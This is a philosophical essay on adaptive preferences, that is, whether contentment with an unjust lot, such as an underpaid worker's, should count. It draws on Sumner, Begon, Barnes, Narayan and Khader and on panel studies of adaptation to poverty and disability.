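Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether anything is wrong in the usual examples, but argues that if something is, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Two sisters, for example, might both earn 60 at a job that should pay 100, and both be content. One gave up hoping for more, while the other has always had modest tastes. Only the first sister's contentment is adaptive, but the employer owes each of them 40 and neither can afford the dentist, so whatever is wrong seems to be the same for both.

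Elster would answer that the first sister has also lost some autonomy, but that is an additional loss and doesn't explain the one both sisters share. Dorsey's conclusion helps the case for counting adapted satisfaction, because it removes a reason for discounting it. But it could equally be a reason to distrust both sisters' contentment as a guide to how they are treated.

Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in her life and bad for her from another. Her argument concerns transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. Suppose a woman of eighteen wants to be an engineer, but the colleges won't admit women, so she goes to work in a clothing factory. By forty she is a skilled cutter, loves the work, and has most of her friends there. Say her life now rates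 an 8, would drop to a 6 if she retrained as an engineer, and would have reached a 9 if she had trained at eighteen.

If a college finally offers her a place, she may do well to turn it down, because her preference for cutting cloth is now good for her and her satisfaction is real. But at eighteen she would have been better off becoming an engineer, with different tastes. Terlazzo argues that both judgements hold on all the most widely defended theories of wellbeing. The example also shows why late redress can be awkward, since a college place she was owed at eighteen may be of little use to her at forty.

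The underpaid worker's case is simpler because she can benefit from an extra 40 a week without becoming a different person. She can keep the friends, the habits and even the cheerfulness she acquired while earning 60. So Terlazzo's argument gives her a good reason to stay in her job if she has come to love it, but it gives her employer no reason to keep underpaying her.

### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

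The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner took a middle position. He wanted a theory that treats a person's own point of view on her life as "authoritative" about how well it is going (quoted in Plant 2025, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*). On this view, it would be strange for something to make her life better for her if it didn't appeal to her. But Sumner didn't accept every report of happiness. He identified welfare with authentic happiness, which requires that a person be informed about her life and endorse it autonomously.

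Suppose the worker is happy on 60 because she thinks everyone at the factory earns 60, but the men beside her earn 100. If the truth would spoil her happiness, Sumner's information condition gives a reason not to take that happiness at face value. If she knows what the men earn and is happy anyway, she meets that condition. To meet his autonomy condition, she must judge her life by a standard that is really her own, and whether it is her own is as hard to settle for Sumner as it was for Elster and Christman.

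The conditions also have an odd consequence if applied strictly. Suppose two workers are equally misinformed about the men's pay, but one is cheerful and the other lies awake worrying about the rent. If only authentic happiness is welfare, the cheerful worker's happiness doesn't count, and it is hard to say why she is better off than the other. It would be more natural to say that her happiness is worth something but doesn't show that her life is going as well as she thinks.

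People can also change their verdicts later. Plant describes someone who was very satisfied with a student life of constant parties, but who becomes puritanical in old age and decides that his life was going badly back then. Subjectivism lets him revise the verdict, which Plant counts among its attractions. The worker could likewise find out about the men's wages and conclude that she had been doing badly for years, but the government's statistics would still include the scores she gave in those years.

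The British economist Richard Layard had fewer reservations than Sumner, and argued that governments should make happiness their aim. Like Bentham, he thought we can explain why health or income matters by the happiness it brings, but that nobody needs a further reason for wanting to be happy. He also co-wrote a 2018 book with Clark and others that defended life satisfaction as a measure because it is "democratic". As Plant quotes them, it lets people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important.

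These are separate arguments, since a person can be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure. Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, points out that anyone who thinks feelings are what ultimately matters should prefer a measure of feelings. But people can answer the satisfaction question in under 30 seconds, whereas a detailed survey of how they felt the previous day takes about 40 minutes. Plant also thinks there may be a democratic duty to respect people's views of what makes their lives go best, even if ignoring those views would be better for them.

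Layard's position has much to recommend it when a person's trouble lies mainly in how she sees her life. He campaigned for wider access to psychological therapy in England. A depressed man whose therapist helps him stop despising himself has gained something real, even if nothing else in his life has changed. A government that counted only external improvements would miss this gain. An official would also be presumptuous to tell the contented worker that she was mistaken about her own happiness.

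The democratic argument is weaker when applied to her wage. A worker can rate her life a 9 by her own standards and still think that 60 is too little, or vote for a law requiring her employer to pay 100. A government that wanted to treat her democratically could ask her whether she supports the law.

### Why repair is usually better

A subjectivist can therefore count the worker's contentment in full and still object to her wage. Suppose she rates her life at 4 when she earns 60 and is frustrated, at 7 when she earns 60 and is resigned to it, and at 9 when her employer pays her 100. Resignation has gained her 3 points, but she is still 2 points worse off than she would be with full pay. Her satisfaction score of 7 doesn't show this shortfall because it measures only how she rates the life she has.

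She also had to live through the time before she adapted. Suppose she adapted after five years and then stayed content for another fifteen. She was 5 points below full-pay satisfaction in each of the first five years and 2 points below in each of the others, so she lost 5 × 5 + 15 × 2 = 55 points. If she had never adapted, she would have lost 100. Adaptation spared her 45 points, but paying her properly would have spared her all 100.

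On this account, the situation is unjust because somebody could have improved the worker's life and had no good reason not to. Subjectivists don't have to call her contentment false or claim that she needs things she would never want. The account also fits Baber's view that unjust institutions keep people from getting what they themselves rank higher.

It does depend on the figures. Full pay has to leave the worker better off than resignation to less pay would, by enough to justify the cost.

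### When wanting less costs less

In the earlier wage example, paying a worker in full cost 40, and a campaign to lower her aspirations cost 5. The comparison below uses the new satisfaction scores.

| What is done for a frustrated worker | Satisfaction | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Campaign persuades her to accept 60 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
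| Employer pays her 100 | 9 | 5 | 40 | 0.125 |

Full pay is better for each worker who gets it. But if the manager spent the earlier budget of 1,000 on the campaign, she would gain 200 × 3 = 600 points, compared with only 25 × 5 = 125 from full pay. Someone who wants the largest total gain will therefore choose the campaign, even though the adaptation it produces is incomplete. At these scores, the campaign gains more points for the same money whenever it costs less than 24 per worker.

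Baber recognizes the problem for theories that equate wellbeing with satisfying desires, understood as cravings. If extinguishing a desire is as good as satisfying it, she writes, we should do whichever costs less. Her theory avoids this because the worker who no longer craves 100 still prefers it. But Baber says that her theory doesn't, by itself, determine how to allocate scarce resources. A utilitarian who adds up gains could accept her ranking and still choose the campaign.

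The comparison changes if the campaign's effect wears off. If the manager had to run it five times to keep a worker content for as long as 40 of extra pay would, it would cost 25, and full pay would be the better use of the money. Contentment that depends on nobody mentioning the men's wages might well be short-lived. How completely and for how long people adapt is an empirical question for psychologists and survey researchers.

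Suppose that adaptation is complete, lasting and free. Without anyone persuading her, the worker has come to rate her life at 9 on her wage of 60, and she would also rate it at 9 on a wage of 100. She has no use for the extra money and no longer wants it. Paying her would lower her employer's satisfaction without raising hers. The argument that repair would have made her better off no longer applies, although she may still have a claim for the years before she adapted, unless she was content from her first day.

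A subjectivist can say that such cases hardly ever happen. That may be true, but then her wage is unjust only if she has not adapted completely. The subjectivist can also defend a general rule that employers must pay in full, as a utilitarian can defend a rule against slavery, but that defence rests on the harm to other workers, not on anything this worker has lost.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers further replies about cases where someone deliberately replaces another person's attitudes to raise her welfare. One reply is that there is a moral constraint against manipulating people without their consent, but according to the essay, such a constraint could oddly forbid, on a person's own behalf, doing what is better for her. Another is that nobody can compare a person's welfare before and after so great a change, but then there would be no welfare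 reason to prevent the change either. The essay concludes that in many cases the manipulation wouldn't be better for the person, even if it increased her wellbeing. That seems right for a worker whose employer has conditioned her to love her wage, but it means that more wellbeing isn't always better for her.

Parfit's example of an addict shows how a subjectivist might try to resist this conclusion. In the version Plant quotes, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose is always available and gives no pleasure or pain. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, the addiction is a benefit, which is hard to believe. Parfit therefore considered counting only global desires, those about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Few people want a life of addiction, so the daily doses wouldn't count in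 its favour.

This helps with the worker as long as she still wants a life in which people treat her fairly. If she has adapted so fully that the life she wants is the one she has, her global desires are as satisfied as her other desires. A consistent subjectivist must then say that she is doing as well on 60 as she would on 100. Someone could accept that and still think her employer should pay her 100, but they would need a different reason, such as that the money is hers.

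## The objection that the diagnosis disrespects the people it describes

The underpaid worker might object to being discussed this way. Philosophers have asked whether her wants are really hers, whether she knows what she is owed, and whether she would still endorse her contentment if she thought about it harder. Suppose she answers that she has thought about it, likes her life, and wants them to stop. Someone who is sure she has adapted can treat that answer as further evidence that she has. Nothing she says could then count against the diagnosis, and people who know her less well than she knows herself would overrule her judgment of her own life.

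Disabled people are often treated this way. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon notes that many rate their lives about as highly as other people do, many refuse cures, and they march in Disability Pride parades. Most people without disabilities still think of disability as a tragedy, and they can keep that view by supposing that disabled people have got used to something terrible.

### Assuming that disability is bad

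The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who regards disabled people as a legitimate minority group (Barnes 2009), thinks that people who make this diagnosis assume what they need to prove. She has criticised Nussbaum's account in particular, on which a preference is adaptive only if the person prefers something worse than what she lacks. Anyone who calls a deaf woman's preference for her own life adaptive must therefore already believe that being deaf is worse than hearing, even though her preference is evidence on that question.

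This argument shows only that the word "adaptive" isn't a reason to ignore her. It doesn't show that deafness is harmless. Elster's account avoids the assumption, but it also covers many harmless changes of mind, so applying his label to her wouldn't show that she was badly off either.

Barnes also argues from history that majorities should distrust their intuitions about disability, because they have such a poor record of judging minorities' lives. In the 1950s most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought it was common sense that being female was worse than being male. Barnes thinks that people who dismiss what disabled people say often commit testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for believing a speaker less than they deserve because of prejudice.

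Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, agrees with much of this but asks which claims it protects. A deaf woman is the best judge of whether she likes being deaf. If she adds that she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she may never have lived. Marsh feels sure he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but he admits he probably doesn't know this. A hearing man who is certain he would be miserable if deaf is also guessing.

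Marsh is most doubtful about claims that disabled people in general are no worse off than others, partly because disabled people disagree about this. He quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily. She says she doesn't hate her life but hates her disability, and she denies that it is a neutral variation. Someone who believes disabled people only when they speak well of disability also ignores some of them.

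Barnes also argued that the appeal to adaptation proves too much, because one could use it to explain away a gay man's happiness. Marsh replies that a sceptic needn't apply it to him, since she can reserve it for conditions she thinks are bad. This is consistent, but it seems to concede Barnes's main point. The sceptic's case then rests mainly on her belief that disability is bad, and the psychology of adaptation adds little to it.

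Marsh's own argument, which is harder to evade, is that everyone adapts. Most people think fairly well of their lives despite illness, disappointment and the loss of people they love. If adaptation discredits the deaf woman's report, it also discredits the sceptic's opinion of his own life. He needs some reason other than adaptation to doubt only hers.

### Interests and entitlements

Begon thinks people use "adaptive preference" for two different things. Some mean a preference that is a poor guide to the person's own interests, typically because it depends on what Colburn calls covert influence. Begon calls this a wellbeing-adaptive preference. Others mean a preference that is a poor guide to what people are entitled to, which she calls justice-adaptive. She first drew the distinction in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015).

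| Person | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to what people are owed? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnap victim who has grown attached to her captor | Yes | Yes |
| Fox who can't reach the grapes | Yes | No |
| Widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough to eat | No | No |

A widow in Sen's example from Bengal may care more about her children's health than her own, or expect them to look after her later. If there isn't enough food for everyone, her preference for putting them first may be perfectly sensible. But an official who concluded that widows need less food than widowers would be making a serious mistake, and one can say so without criticising the widow.

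Sensible people can develop justice-adaptive preferences in several ways. A woman whom employers keep rejecting because of her disability may deliberately turn to friends and hobbies instead. A student may stay away from a university that makes no provision for her but be willing to attend one that did. A man may have learned to think that university isn't for people like him, and this may be consistent with everything else he believes. The student needs a more accessible university, which she can help to design. The man may also need some reason to think he belongs there.

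Begon's test for disregarding a preference is narrower than Nussbaum's. If someone dismisses an opportunity she has never had, Begon thinks her opinion shouldn't determine whether other people are entitled to it. Her opinion can count even if she doesn't value the opportunity, provided she has had the chance to use it. The opinion of a deaf woman who sees no need for music still counts, because the opportunity that matters to Begon is being able to use one's senses, and she can do that without hearing. The test excludes the opinion of a deaf man who concludes that nobody needs meaningful work when employers have always turned him away.

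Begon's test still wouldn't let some people with severe paralysis remove mobility from the list, even if they said it was inessential to a good life, because they can never have the opportunity to move about. She replies that few of them say this. Her test is also asymmetric, since a person must have had an opportunity before she can vote against it, but needn't have lived without it to vote for it. That favours what most people already have, which is close to Barnes's original complaint.

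Begon still calls all these preferences non-autonomous, including the student's. She blames circumstances that left the student no acceptable alternative, but accepts that people may find the description insulting even so. It might be better to drop the word "non-autonomous", since the case against the university doesn't depend on it.

### Bargains that look like submission

Feminists who write about poorer countries have had a similar debate. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two ways of imagining women in other cultures. One is the "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because someone forces her to. The other is the "dupe of patriarchy", who veils because she fully accepts her culture's views about women.

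The Pirzada women whom Narayan discusses fit neither description. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. They joke that they look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves frogs in a well. But many would be uncomfortable without the burqa, which is part of how they see themselves, and they also find it useful. A woman can hurry out in the clothes she wore for housework, or tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, since he won't recognise her if he passes her in the street.

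Narayan describes such women as choosing a bundle. They want some things in it, such as their family's approval, and dislike others, but they lack the power to separate them. She calls this bargaining with patriarchy. *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, by the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti, compares the strategies open to women under different systems of male dominance. The worker's job may be a bundle too. It could come with good friends and a short walk home, as well as a wage of 60, and she can't accept the friends and refuse the wage. An observer who saw only that she stayed might think she approved of her pay.

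Narayan's examples don't rule out that some people take on outlooks that harm them. By Nussbaum's account, Jayamma saw nothing wrong with her wage, so she doesn't seem to have been bargaining over it. But the examples are a good reason to ask people before assuming they have taken on such an outlook. Narayan also suggests that people may see oppression more clearly when it is blatant than when it is subtle. If so, outsiders may be looking for dupes in the wrong places and overlooking some in their own societies.

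*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis on development ethics, begins with a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter to a man with money because she can't feed the girl. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good. Khader counts forced trade-offs like this as one kind of adaptive preference. But the thesis restricts the term to psychological traits that lead people into irrational or uninformed decisions, and argues that applying it to people with few options may do them testimonial injustice.

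The choice of label matters if it affects what an aid worker does next. A lesson on the dangers of child marriage would waste the mother's time, while a reliable supply of food might let her keep her daughter at home. But the daughter is the one who has to marry, and respecting her mother's reasoning doesn't settle what anyone owes the girl.

Khader herself warns outsiders against hasty judgments. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women's Power*, Khader (2017) argues that people easily confuse the unfamiliar with the unacceptable. Someone from a place where everybody eats rice might say that people have a right to rice, when she should have said adequate nutrition. Khader also describes an American audience that heard Sondra Hale present a paper on women in Sudan. Hale reported high rates of employment and political representation among Sudanese women in the 1960s,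 but her listeners were too preoccupied with genital cutting to take this in.

Khader isn't a relativist, and neither she nor Hale was defending genital cutting. She thinks Western feminists spend too much time ranking whole cultures and too little asking which practices would reduce women's oppression in a given place. Answering that question takes a lot of local knowledge, much of which the women themselves are likely to have.

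### What a doctor might ask

A patient may want an operation that she would never have considered in a fairer society, and her doctor can't always wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, Shadi Heidarifar argues that doctors should first examine how the patient came to see her request as possible or necessary. What she calls a subjectivity-first approach covers both the norms and material conditions around the patient and how the patient interprets and copes with them.

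Heidarifar (2026), summarizing the paper in *Before we judge the preference*, says that doctors tend either to override adaptive preferences for the patient's good or to accept them at face value. She proposes that they instead ask how the preference came to make sense in the patient's circumstances, whether the patient has meaningful alternatives and, if not, what would have to change for her to have some.

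Suppose a cleaner with a damaged knee asks for another injection to dull the pain and refuses an operation that would keep her off work for three months. She gets no sick pay and would lose her job if she had the operation. Her preference makes sense, she has no good alternative, and her lack of sick pay is what would have to change. A doctor who asked about her reasons and her alternatives wouldn't think her irrational, and might write to her employer.

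But the doctor also has to decide whether to give the injection this afternoon. Heidarifar says that her questions don't lead to a single answer, and they don't seem to settle how the doctor should weigh the patient's wishes against the risk to her knee. They are more useful to a hospital or government that sees hundreds of cleaners with the same problem.

### Khader's test and Terlazzo's

Begon split the concept in two, but others have tried to keep a single concept and make it more respectful. In *Adaptive preferences* (2015), Rosa Terlazzo distinguished accounts meant to understand wellbeing from political accounts, which are meant to help reduce oppression. She thought the political accounts could borrow from the wellbeing accounts, which were more fully developed. She and Khader both want a political account that identifies the preferences worth worrying about without treating the people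 who have them as incapable of running their lives.

Khader's account is perfectionist because its condition about basic flourishing relies on a view of what is good for people. Under that condition, an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango doesn't count as adaptive, because it does her no harm.

Terlazzo begins with autonomy. As Begon describes her account, a person should be able to reflect on her preferences while she has valuable alternatives that are "live", meaning that she can imagine taking them up, given her present values and ambitions. Terlazzo applies this only to preferences that are central to someone's plans or sense of herself. She doesn't rule out any way of life as such, so a woman could choose a very restricted one and still be autonomous, provided she had live, valuable alternatives.

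These accounts give the same verdict on the girl who never wanted to go to school, but their verdicts on other people can differ. Imagine a healthy, prosperous farmer's daughter who loves farming but never had any other prospect. Khader has no reason to call her preference adaptive, because it doesn't conflict with her flourishing. On Terlazzo's account, her lack of other options, considered alone, counts against the preference. Now imagine a devout woman who eats one meal a day and has never had enough food for two, but would keep fasting if she did. Her preference isn't adaptive on Khader's account, because it would survive better conditions, but on Terlazzo's it counts against the preference that she hasn't yet had the alternative.

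Terlazzo's test seems more respectful. It is less insulting to hear that one never had a choice than that one wants the wrong thing, and an outsider can more easily find out what choices a woman had than what she would want in a better world. But Terlazzo still has to decide which alternatives are valuable, so she too needs some view of what is good for people. She also thinks people would be very unlikely to want their adaptive preferences if they reflected in better circumstances. Begon suspects that this claim involves an unstated judgment about what those preferences are for.

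One could combine the two criteria and worry about a preference only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person had no real alternative. That would exempt the farmer's daughter and people who have freely chosen hard lives.

### Opening options without forcing people to use them

Critics of the capability approach fear that it will lead to paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. The economist Robert Sugden has made this charge against Sen, who wants people to be able to live in ways they have reason to value. Sugden worries that someone else may decide which ways those are. People would find it very hard to stop an official who could also dismiss their objections as adaptation.

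Capability theorists reply that a government should open options and let people decide whether to use them. Begon thinks liberal governments have little reason to go further, since forcing someone to take up an opportunity would usually violate her autonomy. She suspects, though, that Nussbaum may be committed to using such force occasionally. Narayan reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a list of capabilities. She thinks the state should not interfere with a choice made by an adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairments and has not been literally coerced, even if the choice was made under heavy social pressure. She asks readers who favour forcing women to unveil to imagine the police chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub it off. But she supports education, jobs and legal protection, which make it easier for women to refuse.

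This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but it doesn't remove every outside judgment. A government that builds a school has less money for the road the villagers asked for. And Begon thinks some people need help to see why an option might be valuable, so officials may try to raise their hopes, much as the manager in the wage example used posters to lower them. But people who come to want an available option can try it and change their minds. Officials who raise hopes without providing anything will mostly cause disappointment.

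A university can install a lift without deciding whether the disabled students who stayed away were irrational, oppressed or busy. It can also ask them what else would help. Some may still prefer to do something else, but there is much less reason to doubt that preference once they are able to come. Likewise, a labour inspector can make the employer pay the full 100 without telling the worker that she was wrong to be happy with 60.

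## Whether deprived people become content, and what their answers record

The worker who is happy on 60, the fox and the happy slave are all invented. Such cases can show what would follow if people became content with too little, but not how often they do. Psychologists and economists study this adjustment as hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to drift back towards their earlier level after a change for better or worse.

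Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that paralysed accident victims were significantly less satisfied than the comparison group in a famous 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues. Lottery winners were more satisfied, though there were so few of them that this could have been chance. The study therefore didn't settle the matter, as many people think it did, by showing that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else and accident victims are just as happy. Brickman's team also couldn't see whether anyone's satisfaction had fallen or recovered, because they had no earlier answers from the same people. Panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people year after year, are much better suited to tracking such changes.

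### Falling into poverty

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used a German panel of almost 54,000 people who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 at some time between 1985 and 2012. They counted someone as poor if her household's income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They compared each person's answers while she was poor with her own earlier answers, so that lasting differences in temperament would not distort the result.

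Falling just below the poverty line lowered satisfaction by 0.14 points, about as much as getting married raised it. Falling to half the poverty line lowered it by 0.35 points, about as much as separating from a spouse. The economists also followed 8,115 spells of poverty from the beginning to see whether people adapted, and concluded that the possible happy slaves in the survey were "not so happy after all". Satisfaction was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points below its earlier level in the first year, and it stayed in about that range for people who had been poor for two, three or four years.

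Women who had been poor for five years or more did show some recovery, but it came from those who were at least 60 when they became poor. It may have had more to do with getting over a husband's death than with getting used to poverty. People who became poor when they lost their jobs also recovered somewhat, probably because many of them found work again while remaining poor.

Clark and colleagues found no more sign of adaptation when they checked two ways it could have been hidden. People who kept getting poorer might have been getting used to one level of poverty while falling to a lower one, but allowing for how poor people were made no difference. The people who adapt best might also have escaped poverty soonest, but leaving out the shorter spells of poverty made no difference either.

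This seems to conflict with earlier work by Di Tella and colleagues, who used the same German survey and found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. But most changes in income are not falls into poverty, and people may adapt more easily to rises than to falls. Burchardt's *One man's rags are another man's riches* (2004) found evidence of this difference in ten years of British panel data on how people felt about their finances.

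Suppose three people each have 300 a week. One has had 300 for years, another has worked her way up from 200, and the third has come down from 400. If they all judged their income by what they used to have, the second would be the most satisfied and the third the least. Burchardt found that, over several years, people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than people whose incomes had stayed the same, while people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied. The second person has apparently come to take her 300 for granted, but the third still misses the other 100. (From one year to the next, people whose incomes had just risen were also less satisfied than people with steady incomes, which adaptation doesn't explain.)

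This fits poorly with the claim that people resign themselves to having less, but satisfaction is still a poor measure of who needs help, since all three people have the same income. Burchardt concluded that satisfaction scores are a flawed basis for judging inequality because they depend too much on people's pasts.

The German study also leaves out the people Sen was most concerned about. Clark and colleagues excluded anyone who was already poor when first interviewed, because they couldn't tell how long that person had been poor. Most of the people they followed had suffered a sharp loss, and real income fell by over 40% on average. They are therefore like the people of Upper village, who lost their clean water last year, rather than the people of Lower village, who never had any. As a rough guide to how people grew up, the economists compared those whose fathers were well educated with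 those whose fathers weren't, and found similar results in both groups. That is some evidence that a modest background doesn't make poverty easier to bear, but growing up in a German family with little education is a much milder deprivation than growing up without clean water.

### Living on the pavement in Calcutta

Most of the evidence on people who have very little comes from single interviews. Biswas-Diener and Diener (2006), in *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, reported on 186 homeless people: 67 who lived on pavements and railway platforms in Calcutta, 78 in Fresno, California, and 41 in a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average monthly income was $24 in the Calcutta group and $358, including benefits, in the Fresno group. The main measure of life satisfaction ran from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point.

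| | Calcutta | Portland | Fresno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (5–35) | 22.2 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Satisfaction with income (1–7) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with health (1–7) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Satisfaction with family (1–7) | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| How often they felt joy (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| How often they felt sadness (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The people with the least money were the most satisfied with their lives, and the only group above the neutral point. But they reported feeling sad more often than joyful over the previous month. An official who asked them the OECD's main question about life satisfaction might think they were doing fairly well, but would probably be more worried after asking about their feelings.

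They also still minded what they lacked. They rated their satisfaction with their housing at 2.4 out of 7, and they were less satisfied with their health than the Americans were. Biswas-Diener and Diener thought much of the Calcutta group's satisfaction came from other people. Homeless families in Calcutta tend to stay together, whereas the Americans had often lost touch with spouses and children. People in Calcutta who shared their stretch of pavement with more people also tended to be more satisfied. If this explanation is right, many of them were content because they had something valuable rather than because they had lowered their hopes.

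Their view of their income looks more like adaptation. They were still dissatisfied with it, but less so than the people in Fresno, who had about fifteen times as much. All three groups were also surprisingly pleased with their food. Low expectations could explain this, but so could hunger, since hungry people enjoy their meals.

The same psychologists, Biswas-Diener and Diener, found less contentment in an earlier study, *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001). They interviewed 83 slum dwellers, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta, whose overall satisfaction was slightly negative. *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) gives their average as 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.43 for students at Calcutta University. Yet they were more satisfied with each separate part of life, and even income, the lowest, scored 2.12. So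 whether the poor of Calcutta seem content depends partly on whether researchers ask about their whole lives or about the parts.

Neither study can show that anybody adapted, because nobody knows how these people felt before they became homeless, and some may never have had a home. The samples were small, and in the later study an assistant recruited the Calcutta group by word of mouth at two sites. People in different countries may also use the same scale differently.

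### Becoming disabled

Much of the best evidence on adaptation comes from panel surveys, because they interview many people both before and after they become disabled. Becoming disabled isn't in itself an injustice, though, and Barnes would deny that it has to be a misfortune.

Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel whose members rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. They studied people who were too ill or disabled to work, and called the disability moderate if people could still do everyday tasks like dressing and climbing stairs, and severe if there was at least one they couldn't do. They estimated the following losses by comparing each person's satisfaction at different times.

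| Disability | Loss at first | Loss after three years | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | About half |
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | About a third |

The recovery disappeared when the economists also drew on comparisons between different people. By that method, the loss was slightly larger after three years than at first. The psychologist Richard Lucas, who used a similar method on the same surveys, concluded that people essentially do not adapt to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee couldn't fully explain the disagreement.

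A later study, *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing* (Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones, 2024), suggests an explanation. It combined two British panels covering 1991 to 2018, with 64,896 people of working age, and measured distress with a health questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, where higher scores mean more distress. People who later became disabled already averaged 12.7 before they were disabled, compared with 10.4 for people who did not, and those who would be disabled longest were the most distressed beforehand. So comparing people who have been disabled for eight years with other people will make long disability look worse than it is.

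Dickson and colleagues compared people only with themselves and found that distress rose by 3.4 points in the year they became disabled. It was 2.3 points above its earlier level a year later and 1.7 points above it the year after that, with no lasting effect found beyond then. Without this restriction, people in their eighth year of disability still seemed 3.9 points worse off.

Employment didn't recover in the same way. People became less likely to have a job over the years, and by the sixth year those who had one were working about ten hours a week less than before. This pattern worries Sen. A ministry that followed only the distress scores would conclude after three years that disabled people no longer had a problem, while their chances of working were getting worse.

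Other studies have found a similar gap between people's life satisfaction and how they rate their own health. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Both measures dropped sharply and then partly recovered, but life satisfaction recovered more. *Can time heal all wounds*, on about 5,000 older Europeans who developed physical limitations, found that their life satisfaction returned to its earlier level. They also adapted somewhat in how they rated their health, but too slowly to make up for the decline in their health. So people can apparently become satisfied with their lives again while still knowing that they are ill.

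People vary widely around these averages. Boyce and Wood, in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, found that agreeable people regained their lost satisfaction faster and more completely than disagreeable people. Recovery may also involve more than a change of attitude. As Oswald and Powdthavee mention, a blind person might learn to read Braille and be happier at the next interview. She would then be happier because she could read again, not because she had decided that reading isn't worth the trouble.

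Oswald and Powdthavee thought that courts might use results like theirs to set damages. If compensation is meant to restore a victim's earlier wellbeing, a court should award less to someone who will regain part of it without help. A driver who carelessly left a pedestrian severely disabled would then owe less because the pedestrian would, by the figures above, regain about a third of her lost satisfaction. That makes sense if damages are payment for unhappiness. But the pedestrian would also have lost the use of her legs, and perhaps her job, and the driver would not have made up for those losses just because she had managed to get used to them.

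### Accepting an unfair order

A person can get used to paralysis and still think that someone wronged them. The studies so far are about how people feel, but the argument about adaptive preferences is also about whether people come to accept unfair treatment.

*The American Soldier*, the wartime study that Elster cites, is an early example. Samuel Stouffer's research team asked soldiers whether a man with ability had a good chance of promotion. Men in the military police, where promotion was slow, were more positive about the system than men in the Air Corps, where it was fast.

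The sociologist Robert Merton put this down to excessive hopes among the airmen. Elster suggested that the policemen may have been more positive because they had adapted. Where promotion is common and goes to people who deserve it, soldiers no longer need to persuade themselves that rank doesn't matter.

Another sociologist, Raymond Boudon, showed that better prospects can increase frustration even if nobody's hopes are false and nobody's wants have changed. Suppose each branch has 20 men who all want promotion equally, but a man will put in the extra work only if he has at least a one in four chance. With one vacancy, four men will compete and three will be disappointed. With five, all 20 will compete and 15 will be disappointed. The soldiers' answers fit all three explanations. They were also about promotion, so they are weak evidence of how content anybody was with army life.

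System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds more generally that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly. In *Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System* (2003), Jost and colleagues tested a stronger version of the theory. They reasoned that people at the bottom have the most trouble reconciling their own interests with a belief that society is fair, and might resolve the conflict by defending society more than anyone else does. In some American surveys, they found that poorer people were more likely than richer people to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard.

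The stronger version has not held up well. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), Mark Brandt tested it on 151,794 people, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, low-status people trusted and supported the system either less than high-status people did or about as much. In a later study of 12,788 people in 30 countries, *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries* (2020), Brandt and colleagues found that people who placed themselves higher in society generally thought it more legitimate.

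But adaptation can be common even if low-status people don't defend an unfair system more than everyone else does. If 70% of rich people and 50% of poor people thought pay was fair, the stronger version would be false, but half of the poor would still accept their pay. Some of them might have good reasons to think it fair. Brandt's results do show that one can't assume the worst-off people are usually the most accepting.

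People who accept the system may feel better for it. Napier, Suppes and Bettinsoli (2020), in *Denial of Gender Discrimination Is Associated with Better Subjective Well-Being among Women*, found that women who denied discrimination against women tended to report higher wellbeing. This could be because denial is comforting. But women who have experienced less discrimination may also be happier and less likely to believe that women face it, and happy people may take a kinder view of society.

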